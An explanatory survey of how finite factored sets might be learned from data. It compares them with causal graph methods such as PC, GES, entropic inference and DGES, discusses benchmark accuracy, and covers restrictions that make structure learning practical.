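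If coins A, B and C land on 0 with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 70%, then all three match 51% of the time, C is the odd one out 23% of the time, B 15% and A 11%. These four numbers determine the three biases, up to swapping 0 and 1 on every coin. The biases imply that the 11% splits into 5.6% for one value of A and 5.4% for the other. A split of 8% and 3% would contradict the model, although with 1,000 trials it would be only about two standard errors from the prediction.

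If the model passes, it implies that whether A and B match comes strictly before whether A was odd and landed on 1, because the first has the history {A, B} and the second depends on all three coins. As before, this conclusion depends on preferring the smaller model, because the single-factor model also fits.

A program can find the dimension of a model's surface by measuring how the outcome probabilities respond to small changes in each parameter. This dimension can be lower than the number of parameters, in which case it is a better basis for a penalty. Finding the equations that describe the surface is much harder, and Garrabrant doesn't give an algorithm for inferring order from them.

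### Two binary variables with hidden causes

Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, derive such equations and inequalities for two observed yes-or-no variables. They write each outcome's probability as a polynomial in the probabilities of the hidden variables. They then compute a Gröbner basis, which is an equivalent set of equations, and keep those that contain only the observed probabilities. Finally, they add the inequalities needed to keep the hidden probabilities between 0 and 1.

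With two hidden bits, this gives the three product equations for the factorizations of four outcomes. Models with more hidden bits often lead to inequalities. For example, suppose that A is 1 only if hidden bits μ and ν are both 1, and B is 1 only if μ and λ are both 1. With all the hidden bits varying, this model can produce a distribution on four possible outcomes exactly when

P(00) · P(11) > P(01) · P(10).

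The two-bit example fails this test, but exchanging 0 and 1 in its first bit gives the model with the shared switch, which passes.

They prove that every model with finitely many hidden values produces the same set of distributions as some model whose hidden variables are all bits. Any model with one more hidden bit combines two smaller models, with the new bit selecting between them, so these sets of distributions can be catalogued one bit at a time. They finished the catalogue for up to four hidden bits and found nothing new in a large number of five-bit models, but have not proved that larger models add nothing. One of the three-bit models can produce any distribution in which all four outcomes have positive probability, so no data from such a distribution could refute it.

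The tests are exact for each model but assume the probabilities are known exactly. Lee and Spekkens say that in practice one should instead compare how well the models fit a finite sample. They also doubt that the method would scale to more variables or values, because the computation required to find Gröbner bases can grow extremely fast.

They also prove that any model in which one observed variable influences the other has an equivalent in which both depend only on hidden variables. Inferring a causal direction therefore requires a further assumption. A common one is that the effect is the exclusive-or of the cause and independent noise. Under this assumption, the analyst tests whether X causes Y by checking whether X is independent of X xor Y, which is the test behind the two-bit inference. *Causal Discovery in a Binary Exclusive-or Skew Acyclic Model* (2014) uses this kind of model to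 find a causal order for many binary variables. *Causal Order Identification to Address Confounding* (2021) deals with hidden common causes, which earlier methods of this type assumed were absent.

### Choosing the direction with less noise

Murat Kocaoglu and coauthors proposed a different assumption in 2017, which also works for categories without numerical values. If X causes Y, then Y = f(X, E) for some noise E that is independent of X. They assume that this noise has low entropy in the true causal direction. Finding the least possible entropy of E means finding the least random single source that can generate the distribution of Y for every value of X. This is the minimum entropy coupling problem, which they solve approximately with a greedy algorithm.

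In the two-bit example, getting Y from X requires the noise V, which has 0.469 bits of entropy. Getting X from Y requires noise with at least 1.08 bits, so the method gives X as the cause of Y. It would give the same answer for a program that draws Y first and happens to produce these probabilities.

Compton, Kocaoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Entropic Causal Inference*, prove a guarantee for variables with many values. They assume that each variable has n values, that the function f is chosen at random, and that the entropy of the noise stays fixed as n grows. If the probabilities of X are also reasonably spread out, with high probability the noise needed in the wrong direction grows at least in proportion to log log n. The method is therefore almost always right for large enough n, but log log n grows very slowly, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for two bits. Their bound on the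 sample size is n⁸ log⁵ n up to a constant factor, which is more than 100 million for ten values. A simpler rule, which compares the largest conditional entropy in each direction, needs about n² log n samples. In their simulations, the number of samples required grew far more slowly than n⁸.

In other simulations with 40 values per variable, accuracy stayed nearly perfect until the entropy of the noise reached about 80% of the maximum for a 40-valued variable. Accuracy was lower on real data from the Tübingen collection of cause-effect pairs, where Compton and colleagues divided each variable into up to ten levels. The method identified the correct direction for 85% of the 13 pairs in which one direction clearly needed little noise, 74% of 23 pairs under a looser threshold, and 57% of all 85 pairs. Guessing would be right about half the time.

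The assumption can also be false. In an example by Dominik Janzing, a ball rolls toward a place where a wall may or may not appear. Predicting the ball's final position from its starting position requires noise to account for the wall. But the final position may reveal both whether the wall was there and where the ball started, so predicting in the wrong direction, from the final position to the starting one, requires no noise.

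For more than two variables, Compton and colleagues suggest returning to Kocaoglu's original criterion, which minimizes the total entropy of all the independent sources. This criterion can't select a factored set model by itself. The outcome is a function of the factors, so their total entropy is at least the entropy of the outcome, and the single-factor model always reaches that minimum. In the two-bit example, the single-factor model ties with the correct model at 0.938 bits. An analyst would still need to penalize parameters or restrict the permitted models.

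## Restrictions that make structure learning practical

Researchers regularly learn causal graphs on dozens of variables, although even ten variables have far too many possible graphs to list. They do this by restricting the graphs, distributions or kinds of data they consider. Some of these restrictions also work for factored sets, but most require someone to name the variables first, which Garrabrant wanted to avoid.

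### What makes graph learning feasible

Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004) prove in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard* that finding the simplest graph that can reproduce a distribution exactly is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case quickly would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The problem remains hard if each node may have at most three parents, and even if an oracle correctly answers every question about independence, so sampling error isn't the cause.

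Their result covers distributions that come from graphs with hidden variables. The task is much easier if some graph on the observed variables matches the independences exactly and each variable has few neighbors. The PC algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then deletes a link when it finds that the pair is independent given some set of other variables. If no variable has more than three neighbors, the algorithm only needs to condition on sets of up to three variables. For 100 variables, this takes at most 777 million tests, and usually far fewer. Without the limit, each pair would have 2⁹⁸ possible sets to condition on.

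Knowing the order of the variables would reduce the work further. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) points out that one test per pair would then be enough, or 4,950 tests for 100 variables. But using fewer tests can require more data, because the test for the last pair would condition on the other 98 variables. If these are yes-or-no variables, no realistic sample would repeat any combination of their values.

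Their own algorithm learns which variables are ancestors of which while it searches for links. The number of tests it needs depends on the size of the largest group of variables that are all directly linked to one another by arrows whose direction the independences don't determine. They also prove that any method of this kind needs at least 2ˢ − s − 1 tests when there is such a group of s variables, which is about a thousand tests for ten variables and a million for twenty.

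Other methods give each graph a score, such as BIC, and search for the graph with the highest score. Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no arrows, repeatedly adds the one that improves the score most, and then removes any that no longer help. The search is fast because the score is a sum with one term for each variable and its parents, so a new arrow into a variable changes only that variable's term. With enough data and under faithfulness, GES finds the correct graph or an equivalent one, which implies the same independences.

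Finally, many methods assume a particular form for the distribution. If 100 variables have a joint Gaussian distribution, their 5,050 variances and covariances contain everything relevant to independence, whereas 100 yes-or-no variables can need 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 probabilities. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) give an example in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that shows how relying on correlations can go wrong. The noise terms N₁, N₂ and N₃ are independent, with equal variances, and are not Gaussian:

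X₁ = N₁
X₂ = X₁ + N₂
X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃.

Substituting gives X₃ = N₁ − N₂ + N₃, so the covariance of X₂ and X₃ is the variance of N₁ minus that of N₂, which is zero. X₂ influences X₃ directly and the two are dependent, but a method that uses only correlations would delete the arrow between them.

### How well the methods do in practice

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on artificial systems with known graphs and on real data. It measured their accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that a method finds. A perfect score is 1. The table gives average F1 scores for samples of 1,000 observations without interventions.

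| Method | Randomly generated systems | Simulated everyday processes | Systems with exact scientific equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control that orders variables at random | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES, a version of GES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| CDFM, a pretrained neural network | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| TabCausal, a pretrained neural network | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause, a pretrained neural network | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

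PC barely beats the control in the last column, although it makes far fewer mistakes overall, because the control reports many more false arrows.

On 13 real data sets, CDFM had the best average, 0.39, while FoundCause fell to 0.21. When seven of these data sets included interventions, TabCausal reached 0.46. The real graphs come from experts or earlier experiments and may contain errors, so the scores are only a rough guide. Larger samples would probably not close the gap. On artificial systems with 30 variables, FoundCause improved from 0.43 with 100 observations to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000.

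The ranking of methods also depends on the graphs used to test them. Kugler and colleagues compared FLOP, a scoring method designed for Gaussian noise, with DirectLiNGAM, which uses non-Gaussian noise to find the direction of arrows. On random graphs with 50 variables and non-Gaussian noise, FLOP was more accurate, even though only DirectLiNGAM's assumptions held. On chains of 50 variables, DirectLiNGAM was more accurate, because a chain has 50 equivalent graphs and FLOP picks one arbitrarily.

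Graph learning is therefore practical in the sense that the programs finish and do better than guessing, but its accuracy on real data is still modest, even when the variables are given.

### Which of these methods carry over

The limit on neighbors does not carry over to the partitions of an outcome set, because nearly every pair of them is dependent. For example, three independent coins with unrelated biases have eight possible outcomes. Of the roughly 8.6 million pairs of partitions that each have more than one part, only 39 are orthogonal. In each of these pairs, one partition depends only on a single coin and the other depends only on the remaining two.

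Factored sets reduce the number of unconditional independence tests needed, because orthogonality obeys the composition rule. With ten recorded variables, 45 pairwise tests are enough to determine whether the two groups in each of the 28,501 possible pairs of disjoint groups are independent, as long as the pairwise results are correct and faithfulness holds.

A greedy search over factorizations of Ω is also easy to set up. The natural small change is to swap the labels of two outcomes when those labels differ in only one factor, which leaves the other factors unchanged. But this search can stop at a wrong factorization. In the earlier example, three two-valued factors have less likely values with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%. If the search starts with the labels of the 4.8% and 7.2% outcomes swapped, the factors are slightly dependent, but each of the twelve possible small changes makes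 the fit worse. Allowing swaps between any two outcomes solves this case, but nobody seems to have proved a guarantee like the one for GES.

Assumptions about the form of a distribution usually require numerical variables, but the parts of a partition have no numerical values. The closest equivalent for partitions is to label each outcome with a string of bits and allow only factors that are exclusive-or combinations of those bits. This makes the search fast but excludes most factorizations.

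### Describing a large factored set compactly

In Garrabrant and colleagues' translation from graphs to factored sets, a yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no parents needs eight factors, one for each combination of the parents' values. A graph without cycles that has ten yes-or-no nodes, each with at most three parents, needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 × 8 = 63 factors. The first three terms are smaller because, when parents are listed before their children, the first node has no parents, the second has at most one and the third has at most two.

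The set S then has 2⁶³ elements, or about 9.2 × 10¹⁸, although there are only 1,024 visible outcomes. A program would take 292 years to list them all at a billion elements per second. But the graph and 63 probabilities describe the model completely, and a node's history consists of its own factors and those of its ancestors.

Finding the history of a function of the nodes, such as whether an even number of them are 1, takes more work. One way is to compare pairs of visible outcomes. If exactly one node has the same parent values in both outcomes but a different value itself, changing a single factor can turn one outcome into the other. If the function also differs between the two outcomes, that factor belongs to its history. Ten binary nodes give about 524,000 pairs of outcomes, which a computer can check quickly.

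This doesn't scale to 100 nodes, and there is probably no fast method that always works. Given any logical formula about a set of coins, we can add one more coin and define the variable "the formula is true and the extra coin shows 0". The variable's history contains the extra coin exactly when some combination of the other coins makes the formula true, and deciding that is a standard NP-hard problem. So a compact description makes large models manageable only for variables that are nodes or simple functions of nodes.

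### A limited menu of derived variables

Allowing only certain functions of the recorded data can keep the number of variables small. With ten recorded bits, the allowed functions might be each bit and the exclusive-or of each pair of bits. This gives 55 variables and 1,485 pairs of variables to test, whereas the total number of partitions has nearly two thousand digits.

Conclusions from such a menu remain valid for the full set of partitions, because adding correct entries to a database never removes a conclusion. However, the menu may leave out the variable that matters. If someone analyzed the two-bit example with only X, Y, "both are 1" and "at least one is 1", they would find no independent pair and could not infer an order.

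Research on graphs uses a similar set of candidate variables for a different purpose. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) describes exclusive-or as probably the best-known violation of faithfulness, since each input alone may give no information about the output. It proposes looking at several variables together, up to a limit k. With ten bits, allowing exclusive-ors of up to three bits instead of two increases the number of candidate variables from 55 to 175.

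A menu written as a general rule, such as "include every pairwise exclusive-or", assumes less than a list of meaningful variables, but it still depends on how the data were divided into bits. In a discussion of his introductory talk, Garrabrant said his main disagreement with Pearl's approach was about whether variables are real in any sense beyond the information they carry. A menu gives some partitions a special status for reasons unrelated to the information they carry.

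### Few factors per history

Limiting the number of factors in each variable's history is the natural counterpart of limiting the number of parents. Suppose ten recorded variables depend on ten factors. If any nonempty history is possible, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ ways to assign histories. Limiting each history to at most two factors reduces this to about 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which is still too many to list.

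Stronger restrictions can make the problem very easy. In *Low Complexity Gaussian Latent Factor Models and a Blessing of Dimensionality*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2018) study Gaussian variables that each depend on exactly one hidden variable, plus their own noise. Finding the structure then amounts to sorting the variables into groups. Their algorithm's running time grows linearly with the number of variables.

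Adding observed variables can even reduce the amount of data needed, because each one provides more evidence about the same hidden variables. In one setting, with 300 samples, 64 hidden variables and weak signals, perfect recovery is provably impossible with fewer than 584 observed variables. Of the methods tested, only the paper's own improved with more observed variables, though it still performed well short of what the theorem allows.

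However, this restriction removes any order among the recorded variables. Each variable's history contains its own noise, which no other recorded variable shares, so no history contains another. In the two-bit example, Y can come after X only if Y's history has two factors. A useful restriction must therefore let some variables combine the sources of others.

The limit on history size also can't apply to every partition, because the variable that lists all the outcomes has a history containing every factor that affects anything visible. An analyst who assumes small histories must therefore specify which variables have them, and this again means choosing variables.

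### Known deterministic relations

Graph methods have trouble when one variable is a function of others, and Garrabrant's three-bit example shows why. X and V together determine Y, and T depends on Y. Suppose we run PC on all four variables with perfect data.

1. PC finds that X and V are independent and deletes the link between them.
2. T is independent of X given Y, and of V given Y, so PC deletes those links as well.
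3. Once X and V are known, Y can't vary. T is therefore independent of Y given X and V, and PC deletes the last link to T.

T ends up unconnected, although it depends on Y. Factored sets avoid this mistake, and their exact theory correctly places Y before T.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, propose a version of GES that handles such cases. Their algorithm, DGES, has three phases:

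1. It looks for the smallest groups of variables in which some variables determine another.
2. It runs GES but ignores any independence that holds only because the condition determines one of the two variables. This may leave too many arrows.
3. It searches exhaustively among the variables in those groups and their neighbors for the simplest graph that fits.

Under certain conditions, DGES provably recovers the links outside the deterministic groups, and between the groups and other variables, up to equivalence. In the three-bit example, these conditions cover the link between Y and T. The theorem doesn't cover links inside a group, so it doesn't determine the order of X, V and Y. Here, the independence of X and V is enough to orient the arrows into Y, but some cases with overlapping relations remain unsolved.

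In real data from drug trials, with 32 variables and 4,194 samples, DGES detected groups of variables that determine one another, such as height, weight and body mass index. In US census data on five variables, annual income and inflation-adjusted income determine each other. DGES found links between these two and age, sex and occupation, while PC found none. There was no verified graph to compare these results with.

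According to its *DGES* page, the Python library causal-learn finds deterministic groups from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. This test detects only linear relations, so it would miss the group in the two-bit example, where X, Y and their exclusive-or satisfy no linear relation. Another program, Tetrad, includes *PCD*, a variant of PC for deterministic relations.

Grouping variables can also help. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) gives a case where PC misses the link between a pair of variables and a third when it treats the pair's members separately, but finds the link when it treats the pair as one variable. In a factored set, the pair and its members are all partitions, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between grouping the variables and keeping them separate.

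For factored sets, a known formula is useful because it rules out some outcomes. Three columns for X, Y and V would allow eight combinations, but the formula allows only four. A sample alone could not prove that the other four are impossible. Using it gives up little of the original aim if the formula only records how someone computed a column. Specifying how hidden factors produce the outcomes gives up much more, because it supplies most of the structure the method was supposed to find.

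### Interventions and changing environments

Suppose an analyst observes the same process in two environments that differ only in the probabilities of one factor. Any variable whose distribution changes must have that factor in its history, and barring coincidences, the other variables do not. With one such change for each factor, the analyst can determine every variable's history from these comparisons.

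In the two-bit example, X and V are each 0 with probability 10%. If a second environment raises the probability that V is 0 to 30%, the probability that Y is 0 falls from 82% to 66%, while the probability that X is 0 stays at 10%. If a third environment instead raises the probability that X is 0, the distributions of X and Y change but that of V does not. Y therefore depends on both factors and X on only one of them, so X comes strictly before Y.

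Comparing two environments can also take less data than using one. A little over 100 trials in each environment give an 80% chance of detecting the change in Y. Showing that the odds of X have changed by a factor of at most 1.2 takes about 5,700 trials in each environment, or 11,400 in total. With a single environment, showing that X and V are independent to within the same tolerance took 32,000 trials.

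The analyst doesn't need to know what the factor is, only that nothing else changed. Of the four restrictions, this one seems to preserve the most of Garrabrant's aim. But that assumption can fail, and coincidences can still mislead the analyst. For example, if X is a fair coin, Y stays fair whatever happens to V.

Ordinary interventions may change several factors at once. In the translation from graphs to factored sets, forcing a node with three yes-or-no parents to take the value 1 changes all eight of its factors. To use such an experiment, the analyst would treat those eight factors as a block. This is reasonable but assumes that the node is a meaningful variable.

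Some existing methods benefit more from interventions than others. In one test, Li, Liu and colleagues changed several variables in each intervention instead of one. The score of IGSP, a method based on independence tests, fell from 0.40 to 0.13, while GIES's score stayed at 0.48. They suggest that IGSP's score fell because the method had too few samples for each intervention.

### Finding variables in video or language models

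In 2023, David Reber asked on LessWrong whether anyone was looking for an efficient way to discover a dozen or even hundreds of variables with factored sets. He wanted to know whether the method could learn objects and physics from video, or identify concepts inside a language model. Mayer replied that he would probably work on efficient inference.

Twelve two-valued factors produce 4,096 outcomes, which existing algorithms for finite alphabets can handle if someone supplies suitable labels, but a hundred produce about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has the same number of possible outcomes, so a data set of such images may never contain the same one twice. An analyst would have to summarize the images before applying the method, and the summary would largely determine which variables the method could find.

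Researchers in causal representation learning try to recover hidden variables from raw data such as images. Independence alone is often not enough to identify them. If two independent Gaussian variables have equal variances, for example, rotating the plane gives another independent pair with the same joint distribution. Researchers therefore add assumptions or extra data.

*Object centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning* (Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues, 2024) describes two assumptions common to identifiability results in causal representation learning. One is that the hidden variables form a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other is that different lists always produce different observations. Under these and further conditions, one can recover the hidden variables up to some harmless relabeling.

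The second assumption fails for pictures of several objects. If an image contains two identical balls, swapping their order in the list changes the list but not the image. Mansouri and colleagues found that existing methods fail in practice on such images. They combined a neural network that represents objects separately with data on sparse perturbations, which change only a few properties at a time. In simple simulated images, this method separated the properties of each object and needed fewer perturbations than a comparable method that didn't represent objects separately.

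Sparse perturbations are much like environments that change one factor at a time, so the two fields could use similar data. Factored set models can also represent the two balls, since several elements of S may map to the same outcome. But this does not mean that the right model can be identified from data.

Other results rely on assumptions about the graph instead of extra data. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (Ng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under several such assumptions, scoring methods can recover hidden variables that influence each other. The paper counts the free parameters each model leaves in the distribution of the observed variables. Garrabrant's proposal to infer time from dimension needs the same kind of count, so these results might be a useful starting point.

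### Implementations and Garrabrant's priorities

Nobody seems to have published a program that learns factored sets from data, or an experiment that applies them to real data. Garrabrant and colleagues present theorems and constructed examples. *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* translates some classic examples from Pearl's framework, but their structure is known in advance and the paper doesn't use an orthogonality database. According to its introduction, there is little secondary literature on factored sets.

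A first experiment could take a device whose independent sources of randomness are known, scramble the records of its outcomes, and test whether the method recovers those sources. This would be a better test than benchmarks like CausalArena, which check the arrows between named columns, because a factored set method might correctly return a partition that isn't a column.

The lack of an implementation may partly reflect Garrabrant's interests. In the discussion of his talk, he wrote that he was excited about directions other than temporal inference from statistical data. He also thought an introduction for structure learning researchers might start with graphs but would eventually discard them.
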